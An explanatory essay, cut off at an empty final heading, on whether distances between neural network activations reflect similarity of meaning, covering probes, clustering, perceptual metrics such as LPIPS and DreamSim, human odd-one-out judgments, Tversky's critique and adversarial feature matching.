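# Do neural networks place inputs with similar meaning close together?

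## How activations give a distance between inputs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It does this in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear rule, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for an input is called an *activation vector*. If the list has d numbers, they are the coordinates of a point in the layer's d-dimensional *activation space*. Each input therefore has a point in this space, and the distance between two inputs is the distance between their points.

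Nothing in the definition of a neural network makes distance in this space follow meaning, and most networks are trained on some other task, such as naming objects or predicting words. Still, textbooks often describe similar things as being close together, and systems that search for pictures or documents by nearest vector rely on this being roughly true. Only experiments can show whether two photographs of the same breed of dog are close together, whether two sentences that make the same claim are, and whether true statements are separate from false ones.

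### Which layer, and which token

A network with fifty layers produces fifty activation vectors for the same photograph, so the photograph's position depends on the layer. Researchers usually study one layer at a time because, in a network where information only flows forward, the vector at one layer fully determines everything that comes after it (Bau, 2024, *Geometry of Distributed Representations*).

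The distances between inputs depend heavily on the choice of layer. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) tested how well a linear classifier could name the category of a photograph from the activations at each depth of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The linear classifier got 99% of unseen photographs wrong at the input and 31% wrong after the last block of layers. Part of this drop may come from the method, since they reduced each channel to one number, which leaves three numbers at the input and 2,048 at the end. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks of equal width, so depth itself makes a difference. Later layers can't add information about the photograph that the pixels lacked, but they do change how the points are arranged.

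For text, we must also choose where in the input to measure. A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a transformer (the design behind most current language models) computes a vector for every token at every layer. Most studies of truth in language models measure the *residual stream*, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. In a model that predicts the next token, the vector at a position depends only on that token and the ones before it, a fact that *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) uses to recover whole prompts from activations. So "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" have identical vectors at "Paris", "is" and "in", and measuring at any of these tokens would put the true statement and the false one in exactly the same place. A common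 choice is therefore the last token, whose vector can depend on the whole sentence.

### The induced distance

Write h(x) for the activation vector of input x at the chosen layer and, for text, the chosen position. The *induced distance* between two inputs is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their vectors:

d(x, y) = ‖h(x) − h(y)‖

The double bars mean to square each coordinate, add the squares and take the square root. The distance is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third input never makes it shorter. Unlike everyday distance, it can be zero between two different inputs, so mathematicians call it a pseudometric. The distance is zero, for example, between the two Paris sentences at the word "in". It can also be zero when a network replaces every negative number with zero, as is common in image networks. If a layer's only unit came to −3 for one picture and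 −5 for another, both would become 0.

By contrast, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in a standard transformer language model with smooth components and random starting weights, different prompts get different last-token vectors with probability one, and that this remains true after ordinary training. Exceptions have to be constructed deliberately, for example by giving two vocabulary items the same starting vector. The researchers also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two that were identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last.

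The theorem also applies to paraphrases, so two sentences with exactly the same meaning still get different vectors. Since the distance between them can't be zero, shared meaning can only show up as a distance that is small compared with others. We can't tell whether 0.620 is small or large without knowing how far apart ordinary prompts are at that layer.

Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so the induced distance between pictures also has a local form. If δ is a tiny change to the pixels, the activation vector moves by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of rates at which each activation changes with each pixel. The squared distance is about δᵀJᵀJδ. The matrix JᵀJ, called the *pullback metric*, shows which changes to a picture a layer magnifies and which it nearly erases. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) uses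 this metric to compare networks.

### Angles and rescaled distances

Much of the literature on text uses *cosine similarity* instead, the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors:

cos(x, y) = h(x)·h(y) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(y)‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so doubling one has no effect. Adding the same vector to every point can change it, even though the straight-line distances between points stay the same. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) shows that rewriting a network's weights can also change its cosine similarities without changing its outputs.

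*Mahalanobis distance* corrects for the fact that activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others:

d_M(x, y) = √( (h(x) − h(y))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − h(y)) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies over a dataset and how the coordinates vary together. If they vary independently, the formula is equivalent to dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before measuring Euclidean distance. More generally, Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after *whitening*, which rescales activation space so that the data vary equally in every direction.

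The distance depends on which covariance is used for Σ. Bau describes how Park, Choe and Veitch compute it from a language model's output vocabulary, whereas his own laboratory has made similar corrections using statistics of the inputs. He leaves open whether the two methods are equivalent.

### Three claims about the same points

People who write that a network "represents" truth, or that it "groups" dogs with dogs, may have any of three claims in mind.

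The weakest claim is that the property is *linearly separable*. This means a flat boundary puts every true statement on one side and every false one on the other, so there are weights w and an offset b such that w·h(x) + b is positive for every true statement and negative for every false one. *Sparsity-Probe* (2021) gives the equivalent definition that the convex hulls of the two groups (the shapes formed by stretching a skin tightly around each) do not intersect. The gap between the groups can be arbitrarily small.

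Researchers test separability with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from activation vectors. A linear probe fits w and b to labelled examples and leaves the network unchanged, which is why Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. They also warned about overfitting. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can divide almost any d + 1 points however they are labelled, so a probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers could perfectly separate 4,097 statements labelled true or false at random. Perfect linear separation of training data also occurs in practice. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports testing for it on six datasets at 28 layers each and finding it in 152 of the 168 combinations. A probe's score therefore means little unless it is measured on examples outside its training set.

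That score is often an *AUROC*, the chance that the probe scores a random true item above a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 5, 4 and 1 and three false ones score 3, 2 and 0. The true statement scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be 1 whether the gap between the true and false items' scores is wide or only a thousandth of a unit.

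A stronger claim is that the property forms *clusters*, groups of points that lie closer to one another than to points outside the group, and that an algorithm can find these groups without labels. The best-known algorithm, k-means, places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. If the points fill a region evenly, there are no clusters to find, but as *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) points out, a probe trained with labels can still divide them.

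Researchers also look for clusters by eye, usually after *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional picture of a space with thousands of dimensions. Because PCA chooses directions by variation alone, without using labels, a property that accounts for little of the variation may not be visible in the plot.

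The strongest claim is that, across all pairs of inputs, the more alike two inputs are in meaning, the shorter the distance between them. For a yes-or-no property, this implies the other two claims. If every pair with the same truth value lies closer together than every pair with different values, then an algorithm that joins the nearest points first will recover the two groups. A flat boundary must also separate the groups, because if their convex hulls shared a point, then with suitable weights the average squared distance between the groups would equal the average within them, and some mixed pair would be at least as close as some matching pair. For a graded property, the strongest claim doesn't imply clusters. Colours, for example, could run smoothly along a curve, with similar colours close together and opposites far apart.

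### Four statements about two cities

A small invented example shows how far the claims can come apart. Suppose that activation space has just two axes, topic and truth, and that four statements sit at these points:

- "Paris is in France" (true-Paris) at (10, 1)
- "Paris is in Japan" (false-Paris) at (10, −1)
- "Tokyo is in Japan" (true-Tokyo) at (−10, 1)
- "Tokyo is in France" (false-Tokyo) at (−10, −1)

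Truth is perfectly separable. A probe that reads only the second coordinate gives both true statements 1 and both false ones −1, for an AUROC of 1. The distances look quite different. Here they are from true-Paris:

| To | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| false-Paris | 2 | 0.98 | 2 |
| true-Tokyo | 20 | −0.98 | 2 |
| false-Tokyo | 20.1 | −1 | 2.83 |

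The nearest neighbour of the true statement about Paris is the false statement about Paris, at distance 2, while the true statement about Tokyo is at distance 20. Each of the four statements has a nearest neighbour with the opposite truth value. K-means with two clusters will group the statements by topic, Paris or Tokyo, and the first principal component is the topic axis, which carries 100/101 of the variance.

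Dividing each axis by its standard deviation, which is 10 for topic and 1 for truth, moves the points to the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). True-Paris is now 2 from both false-Paris and true-Tokyo, so k-means scores grouping by city and grouping by truth equally. Rescaling has changed the distances, but the probe separates true from false statements as well as before. Whitening gives the two axes equal variance whatever the data, so the equal distances don't show that truth and topic matter equally to the network. Stretching the truth axis a hundredfold instead would make the two true statements each other's nearest neighbours.

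*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from an earlier paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), in which a small network learned to answer two separate yes-or-no questions about the same input. One answer was an easy linear function of the input and the other was a hard nonlinear one. The network answered both questions perfectly on unseen inputs, but in the activations just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The leading principal components showed clear clusters only for the easy feature. Training the network on the hard question first reduced this difference. The share of variance a feature accounts for therefore depends partly on when the network learned it, so it seems like a poor guide to how much the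 network relies on that feature.

*Contrastive Tuning* (Lehner, Alkin and colleagues, 2023) tested a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection. A linear probe named the right category for 78.0% of pictures, and classifying each picture by the labels of its nearest neighbours worked for 61.1%. When k-means groups were matched to the categories as well as possible, the match was 11.1%. On a subset with fifteen breeds of dog, k-means produced one group of dogs indoors and another of dogs outdoors. The activations contained information about the breed, but the background had more influence on the distances.

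They then trained the network slightly further, without labels, to pull similar pictures together. Probe accuracy, which measures separability, rose only to 81.5%, while the k-means match rose to 58.0%, so the clusters changed much more than separability did. Neither measure can reliably replace the other during training. *Label-free Monitoring of Self-Supervised Learning Progress* (2024) compared probe accuracy with a label-free score, the agreement between two clusterings. Accuracy and agreement rose together under one training method (SimCLR), but under another (SimSiam) they were unrelated or moved in opposite directions.

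A distance adds up differences in every property, so any single property can have little effect on it. Similarly, *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) argues that several common measures for comparing two networks' activations amount to an average over many possible linear readouts. Such an average gives little information about any one readout, including one for truth.

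### What would count as evidence

Evidence for separability would be a probe that ranks true statements above false ones on material outside its training set, preferably on other topics. The probe should also beat the same probe on a network with random weights, because even random layers can help a probe. In Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits, untrained layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe that stays near an AUROC of 0.5 at every layer and position, despite plenty of training data, counts against separability, but the information may still be present, since a curved boundary might divide the points.

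Showing that activations cluster by truth requires a label-free method whose groups match truth better than they match topic, length or wording. The test means little unless the data also vary in those other ways. If every sentence follows one template about one subject, truth may be the main thing that varies, and a clean split is then partly due to the choice of sentences. Groups that match some other property are evidence against the claim, as with the indoor and outdoor dogs. A poor k-means result alone is weaker evidence, because k-means favours compact, rounded groups and can miss long or curved ones.

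The distance claim is the hardest to support. Testing it requires similarity judgments based on people or known facts, not on the network itself. Across many pairs, inputs judged more similar should lie closer together. The most informative pairs are those with similar wording but different meanings, or the reverse. A sentence may differ from its negation by only one word and share almost no words with its paraphrase. If sentences regularly lie closer to their negations than to their paraphrases, distance reflects wording rather than meaning. Researchers should also choose the distance measure before they see the results, given how easily the Paris statements changed neighbours. A reversal that appears under Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance is much stronger evidence than one that appears under only one of them.

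## Do image-network distances match people's judgments of likeness?

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published AlexNet, an image classifier. For each of five test photographs, they found the six training photographs whose activation vectors in the last hidden layer were nearest by Euclidean distance. The photographs nearest to one of an elephant showed other elephants, often in quite different poses, so the matching photographs weren't close pixel by pixel.

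This demonstration used only a handful of examples and no similarity judgments from people. AlexNet had also learned from category labels, so there was already some reason to expect it to place elephants near other elephants. It is harder to predict whether distance follows likeness where the labels don't help, such as between two damaged copies of one photograph, or among a lizard, a dog and a fern.

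### Two damaged copies of one patch

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) showed people a patch of a photograph with two altered versions and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 of these judgments, using a format called a *two-alternative forced choice* test. The patches were only 64 pixels on each side, so that people would judge appearance and not the content of a scene. The researchers made some of the altered versions by blurring the original, adding noise, shifting its colours or running it through an imperfect image-processing network. Others came from real software for tasks such as sharpening video.

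Their distance measure is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It uses a convolutional network, which computes a grid of vectors at each layer, one vector for each position in the picture. Each coordinate of these vectors is a channel, a feature that the layer computes at every position. The distance between two patches takes four steps:

1. Run both patches through the network and keep the grids from several layers (five for AlexNet).
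2. Divide the vector at each position by its own length, so that only its direction matters.
3. Subtract one patch's vector from the other's at each position, multiply each channel's difference by a weight for that channel, then square the results and add them.
4. Average over the positions in each layer and add the layers' averages.

As a formula:

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σᵢ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗᵢ(x) − ŷₗᵢ(x₀))‖²

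Here l runs over layers and i over the Nₗ positions in a layer. The symbol ŷ is a vector after step 2, wₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel. If every weight is 1, each squared difference equals 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so the measure is an average of cosine distances. The trained AlexNet measure has only 1,152 weights, none negative and about half zero.

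A measure's score is the share of human judgments that it agrees with. Nothing can reach 100%, because people disagree with one another. If four people out of five prefer one version, a measure that gives the majority answer scores 80% on that patch. A person who answers in the same proportions scores 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, on average. Zhang and colleagues report these averages over six test sets:

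| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance between pixels | 63.2% |
| SSIM (a hand-designed formula for local structure) | 63.1% |
| FSIM (another hand-designed formula) | 63.8% |
| Network with random weights | 64.3% |
| Network trained without labels (BiGAN) | 68.4% |
| AlexNet, all channel weights equal | 68.9% |
| AlexNet, channel weights learned from people | 69.8% |
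| People | 73.9% |

Guessing would score 50%. AlexNet with equal weights closes slightly more than half the gap in score between pixel distance and people, although its training included no similarity judgments. The network with random weights barely improves on pixel distance, so the gain comes from training, not the layered design. Category labels don't seem to be essential, since a network that learned by solving jigsaw puzzles scored 68.1%.

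In the first test, people could decide for themselves which kind of likeness to judge, so the researchers added a second test that left less room for choice. They showed people the original patch and the altered one for one second each, then asked whether the two were the same. Measures that did well on the first test also did well on this one, with a correlation of 0.928.

This is good evidence for the distance claim, but only for how small image patches look. Training the networks further on human judgments had limited benefits. Retraining all of AlexNet raised its agreement with people on the researchers' own distortions from 76.8% to 80.6%, close to the human score of 82.6%. But on the output of real software, its score fell from 65.0% to 64.3%. In all three networks tested, learning only the channel weights gave a better score on real software than retraining the whole network.

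### Whole pictures

LPIPS compares matching positions, so moving an object across the picture counts as a difference. Fu, Tamir and colleagues built DreamSim (2023) to compare whole pictures, including their layout and content. It uses several networks to compute one embedding (a vector that summarises the whole input) for each picture. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings (*Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, 2024). The researchers tuned the embeddings on human judgments of synthetic pictures. Their dataset has 20,019 triplets, each with a reference picture and two variations, according to *DiffSim* (2024). *LipSim* (2023) reports that LPIPS and DreamSim both drew on two kinds of judgment, forced choices and same-or-different answers.

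Other researchers have since tested DreamSim on their own images. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people said whether a generated scene was the same as the original. Small DreamSim distances predicted "same", but a score based on pixel differences did not predict their answers. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether measures place two crops of one real texture closer together than a real crop and an imitation, using 10,000 pairs for each comparison. DreamSim did so more consistently than LPIPS or DISTS. However, *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) points out that DreamSim is biased, penalising flaws in prominent objects more than flaws in the background. Because DreamSim was trained on people's judgments, its agreement with them is weaker evidence about neural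 networks in general than AlexNet's score with equal weights.

No newer measure has clearly replaced either of these. Both were still in use in 2026, alongside newer ones such as DiffSim, which takes its features from image generators. The most ambitious replacement so far does not use a single similarity score. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026), people saw three generated pictures and picked the one that differed most in a named aspect, such as colour, pose or background. The dataset has over a million votes on 24,342 triplets. One example in the paper shows a cow statue and four other pictures that resemble it in different ways, one in colour and another in pose, so none is obviously the most similar overall.

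Wang and colleagues used these votes to train TPIPS, a model that takes two pictures and a named aspect and rates how similar the pictures are in that aspect. Their most accurate version processes both pictures and the text together, so a picture's vector depends on the aspect and the other picture, and the picture has no single fixed point in activation space. A second, less accurate version encodes each picture separately, which makes searching large collections faster.

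### Which object is the odd one out?

Two versions of a patch always have a lot in common. The main source of human judgments about likeness between different kinds of thing is THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 nameable objects. People see three objects and pick the one least like the other two. The dataset holds 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025, *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*).

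Some triplets, such as cat, dog and candelabra, are easy, but others, such as knife, table and candelabra, have no obvious answer. When 25 people each answered the same 1,000 triplets, the best possible prediction would have matched 67.2% of their answers, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, ran the same task on a wide range of image networks, using the 1.46 million human answers available at the time. They computed the cosine similarity of each of the three pairs, found the most similar pair, and took the remaining object as the network's answer. If the similarities are 0.6 for cat and dog, 0.2 for cat and candelabra, and 0.1 for dog and candelabra, the answer is the candelabra. It would still be the candelabra if cat and dog had a similarity of only 0.21. A high score therefore shows that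 similarities tend to come out in the right order within a triplet, not that their sizes are right.

Larger networks agreed with people no more than smaller ones did. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs was almost unrelated to agreement with people, with a correlation of 0.099. Better classifiers did score higher on a control task whose right answers came from the category groups of another photo collection, so people's choices evidently depend on more than those groups.

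The training objective mattered much more than the network's design. ResNet-50 scored quite differently when trained with different objectives, while different designs trained with the same objective scored similarly. Among networks trained without labels, SimCLR and MoCo-v2 matched people's judgments better than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg, even though those three classify ImageNet better. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 are trained to place two versions of a picture close together and different pictures farther apart, and the other three lack the second part of that objective.

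Networks trained on captioned pictures or very large photo collections generally agreed with people best, but the caption-trained networks were among the worst on triplets where the shared property was being a vehicle. The last layers matched people best on the odd-one-out task, whereas earlier studies of distorted patches found the best match in the middle layers of small networks.

### Learning a distance from people's answers

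A network might contain the features that people use but give them the wrong importance. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues multiplied each activation vector x by a matrix W, which can stretch, shrink and mix the axes of activation space. They then set the similarity of objects i and j to

Sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ)·(Wxⱼ)

and turned the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. The probability that k is the odd one out is

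exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

An algorithm chose the W that made people's answers most probable, with a penalty on large entries. The researchers then tested W on objects not used in the fitting.

Under W, the squared distance between two objects is (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀWᵀW(xᵢ − xⱼ). This is the squared Mahalanobis distance with Σ⁻¹ replaced by WᵀW, which comes from human answers.

The transform helped substantially. All the caption-trained networks, and one trained on three billion photographs, reached between 60% and 61.5%. The same matrices also improved the match with two other sets of human judgments, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together. Neither set was used to fit W, so the improvement wasn't limited to the task used for fitting.

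A linear transform can't add information that the activations lack. These results therefore suggest that the activations contain most of the features people use, in a form that a simple readout can reach, but that the network's distances weight those features differently than people do. The results support the previous section's information claim more strongly than its distance claim.

Some disagreement remained after the transform. VICE, a model that learns a fixed list of numbers for each object from human answers without processing the pictures, reaches about 64%. Concepts such as food and animals were easy to recover from the networks, while sports equipment and royal objects were harder. More data may not help much, since the caption-trained networks scored similarly after learning from between 400 million and 6.6 billion pictures.

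### Close relatives and distant ones

Random triplets mix easy comparisons with hard ones. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected a new set of human answers, called Levels, that separates three kinds of triplets. Coarse triplets have three objects from broadly different categories, while fine triplets have three from the same category. Boundary triplets test whether the answer follows the boundary between two categories.

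They also trained networks to agree with people at all three levels, using a method they call AligNet. They first used the THINGS answers to fit a transform like W to one large network. They then used the transformed network to generate artificial answers for many triplets of ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks to reproduce those answers.

| Triplets | Original networks | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
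|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4% to about 93% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The original networks did best on boundary triplets. On coarse triplets, the weakest network, a classifier called ViT-B, scored less than three points above chance. It placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. AligNet moved the lizards closer to other animals. The trained networks could score higher than the rate at which people agree with one another, because they were scored against the majority answer and individuals often gave a different one.

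AligNet improved the networks' fit to people's response times as well as to their choices of object. On coarse triplets, response times had almost no relation to how evenly matched the three similarities were in the original networks (correlations of about 0 to 0.18). After AligNet, the correlations were around 0.5.

Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in clusters, using the silhouette coefficient, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Without extra training, the coefficient was 0.231 for pictures grouped into 50 concrete categories, 0.144 for eight broader categories such as clothing and birds, and 0.044 for the three broadest. Concrete categories such as "dog" therefore formed somewhat better clusters than broad ones such as "animal", but neither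 kind was very distinct.

A larger network was better at recognizing concrete categories but not broad ones. In one test, versions of DINOv2, a network that learns without labels, saw one example of each category and then had to categorize new pictures. Going from 22 million to 304 million parameters raised accuracy on concrete categories from 74.9% to 85.9%, but accuracy on broad categories fell from 54.4% to 52.8%. Training on brain scans of people looking at pictures helped more, raising the silhouette coefficient for the broadest categories to 0.127 and agreement on the THINGS task from 43.7% to 49.9%.

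A photograph's nearest neighbours can look convincing to an untrained eye even when the long distances mean little. The AlexNet elephant example tested only short distances.

### Tversky's objection

All of this assumes that human likeness behaves like a distance, at least roughly. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that it doesn't. A distance is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Tversky proposed that people compare features instead. If A and B are the sets of features of two things a and b, the similarity of a to b is

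s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

The function f measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term measures the features a and b share, the second those only a has, and the third those only b has. When a is compared with b, a's distinctive features matter more than b's if α is larger than β. A little-known country is then scored as more similar to a famous one than the famous one is to it.

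His second point was that judgments of likeness depend on context. When people were asked which country was most like Austria, they mostly chose Sweden if the other options were Poland and Hungary, but Hungary if Norway replaced Poland. Fixed distances can't produce both results, because Austria would have to be closer to Sweden than to Hungary in the first case and closer to Hungary in the second.

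The argument is valid and rules out a perfect match between human similarity and any induced distance. How far the match falls short in practice depends on the task. VICE gives each THINGS object a fixed position, regardless of the other two objects in the triplet, and still comes within about three points of the ceiling. That gap includes every source of error, so context effects from the third object can't be large on average for random triplets. The odd-one-out task can't reveal asymmetry, because participants never judge separately whether a is like b and whether b is like a.

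The psychologist Robert Nosofsky offered a way to keep the geometry in 1986. Objects stay where they are, but the importance of each axis changes with the context. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, a paper Nosofsky co-wrote, give the distance as

dᵢⱼ = √( Σₘ wₘ (xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ)² )

where xᵢₘ is the position of object i on axis m and wₘ is the attention weight on that axis. Similarity then falls off as exp(−c·dᵢⱼ), where c sets how fast. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. Put colour and shape on two axes, with the red circle one unit from each of the others. If colour has weight 0.8 and shape 0.2, the red square is at distance 0.45 and the blue circle at 0.89. Swapping the weights swaps the distances. This accounts for context, but a weighted distance is still the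 same in both directions, so it leaves the asymmetry of North Korea and China unexplained.

Sanders and colleagues tested such spaces on 360 photographs of rocks. They asked vision-language models to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9, and built an eight-dimensional map from each model's ratings. With equal weights on the axes, the maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 were better than a map built from human ratings at predicting how people sort rocks into types. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so noise in those ratings may explain part of the advantage. The vision-language maps come from the models' answers, not their activations. The researchers also built maps from distances between activation vectors in two other networks, an image encoder trained with captions and ResNet-50. Those maps captured how light or dark a rock is but had almost no axis for red versus green,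 with correlations of 0.09 and 0.009.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, let the weights depend on a context picture. Their data came from people who saw a query picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The researchers combined the two chosen pictures with one unchosen picture, treated the unchosen one as the odd one out, and used the query as the context. The similarity of pictures i and j in context c was

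s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

Here A_c is a matrix that a small network computes from the query picture. Unlike Nosofsky's weights, it can stretch space in any direction, not only along fixed axes. The resulting similarity was compared with two alternatives that do not change with context, the network's original similarity and a version with a single learned transform.

| Network | Original | One learned transform | Transform depends on query |
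|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT after AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

The context adds 7 to 10 points for every network. In one example, the three pictures are a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, and the query is a deer. People leave out the canoe. The model without context leaves out the dog, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles.

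It is less clear that this shows distances changing with context. The canoe is also the picture least like the deer, and a fixed distance could identify it if the deer were included in the comparison. The context model can make this comparison. If A_c is c·cᵀ, where c is the query's vector, then s(i, j | c) becomes (c·xᵢ)(c·xⱼ), and as long as these similarities are positive, the product is largest for the two pictures most like the query. The fixed alternatives don't use the query picture, so some of the context model's gain, perhaps much of it, may come from this extra information. A fairer baseline would use one fixed distance to pick the picture farthest from the query. Born and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that people never judged whether the two chosen pictures were like each other.

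### What a good fit shows after training on people

A transform can overfit, just as a probe can. ResNet-50 gives 2,048 numbers for each picture, more than the 1,854 objects in THINGS. If the objects' vectors are linearly independent, we can find a matrix W that moves them into any arrangement we choose, including the one that best matches people's judgments. This is why Muttenthaler and colleagues tested W on new objects.

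Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, asked whether even that test can identify the network most like people. For each of 20 networks, they fitted a transform to about 4.5 million THINGS answers. They then picked one network, used its transformed similarities to generate artificial answers as inconsistent as real people's, and fitted new transforms for all 20 networks to those answers. If predictive accuracy identifies the right arrangement, the network that generated the answers should predict new ones best.

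With 4.2 million artificial answers for training, the test correctly identified the network that had generated them less than 80% of the time. With 100,000, a more typical size for an experiment, it was right less than half the time. This was better than guessing, which would be right 5% of the time, but the errors were systematic. The test repeatedly picked one caption-trained ResNet-50 for answers that other networks had generated. Limiting every network to 500 principal components, so that all the transforms had the same number of parameters, did not improve the results. Networks whose distances changed a lot under the transform were especially hard to identify.

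On the real human answers, several networks came close to the ceiling after the full transform, and none was significantly better than all the rest. A good score on new pictures shows that a linear readout can recover much of people's similarity judgments from the activations. The score alone doesn't show that the networks all arrange objects as people do, because the transform may have done most of the arranging.

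Less flexible transforms made the source network easier to identify but predicted people's judgments less well, and the original similarities predicted them worst. Avitan and Golan suggest putting tighter limits on the transform and choosing pictures for which the networks' predictions differ. Random triplets do little to distinguish the networks because many resemble the cat, dog and candelabra example, where networks with very different distances can give the same answer.

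## Different pictures with nearly the same activations

In the studies of human judgment, researchers started with pictures that people had compared and checked whether the distances between activation vectors matched those comparisons. Researchers can also look for two pictures that look nothing alike but have almost the same activation vector. One such pair disproves the claim that distance reflects similarity for all inputs, and an algorithm can make one from almost any two photographs.

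### One photograph with another's activations

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, began with two unrelated photographs, such as a car (the source) and a dog (the guide). They then searched for a picture that people would take for the original car but whose activations at a chosen layer matched the dog's. With s for the source, g for the guide and δ for the change to the pixels, the search looks for the δ that minimises

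‖h(s + δ) − h(g)‖², subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The limit ε was usually 10, on a colour scale from 0 to 255. An optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusted the pixels within this limit to shorten the distance, without using category labels. The resulting pictures looked like the source, with no visible trace of the guide.

Most of the tests used the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. With a limit of 10, the altered picture's distance from the guide averaged 12% of the original distance between source and guide. With a limit of 5, it averaged 32%. Early layers were harder to match. At the second convolutional layer, the average was 66% with a limit of 10.

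To check whether 12% was a small distance for that layer, Sabour and colleagues compared it with the distances between ordinary photographs. The altered picture was much closer to its guide than photographs in the guide's category typically were to their nearest neighbours. In 71% of pairs, the altered picture and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours, and in 95% they shared at least two. AlexNet gave almost the same results (72% and 97%). The nearest-neighbour search that found elephants for an elephant would therefore usually find the same photographs for the altered car as for the dog. CaffeNet also assigned the altered picture to the guide's category in 95 of 100 cases, and never to the source's.

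The altered pictures don't stand out in activation space either. Sabour and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the guide's neighbours and found that the altered picture's vector matched it about as well as an ordinary photograph's would. An older kind of adversarial picture, made only to be mislabelled, didn't match as well.

The local formula Jδ does not fully explain this, even though a small change to each of 154,587 input values can add up. When the researchers replaced the network with that linear approximation and ran the search again, the distance never fell below 80% of its original value. The network's curvature must therefore matter even over a range of a few colour levels.

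Training doesn't seem to cause this weakness. In a CaffeNet with random weights, the search reached 26% of the original distance, and with random orthogonal weights it reached 12%, the same as in the trained network. Training had brought AlexNet's distances closer to people's judgments of damaged patches, but it evidently doesn't remove the weakness.

The method sometimes needed visible changes to handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures. The altered pictures were also specific to one network. Other networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the guide's category.

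### Matching a photograph from noise

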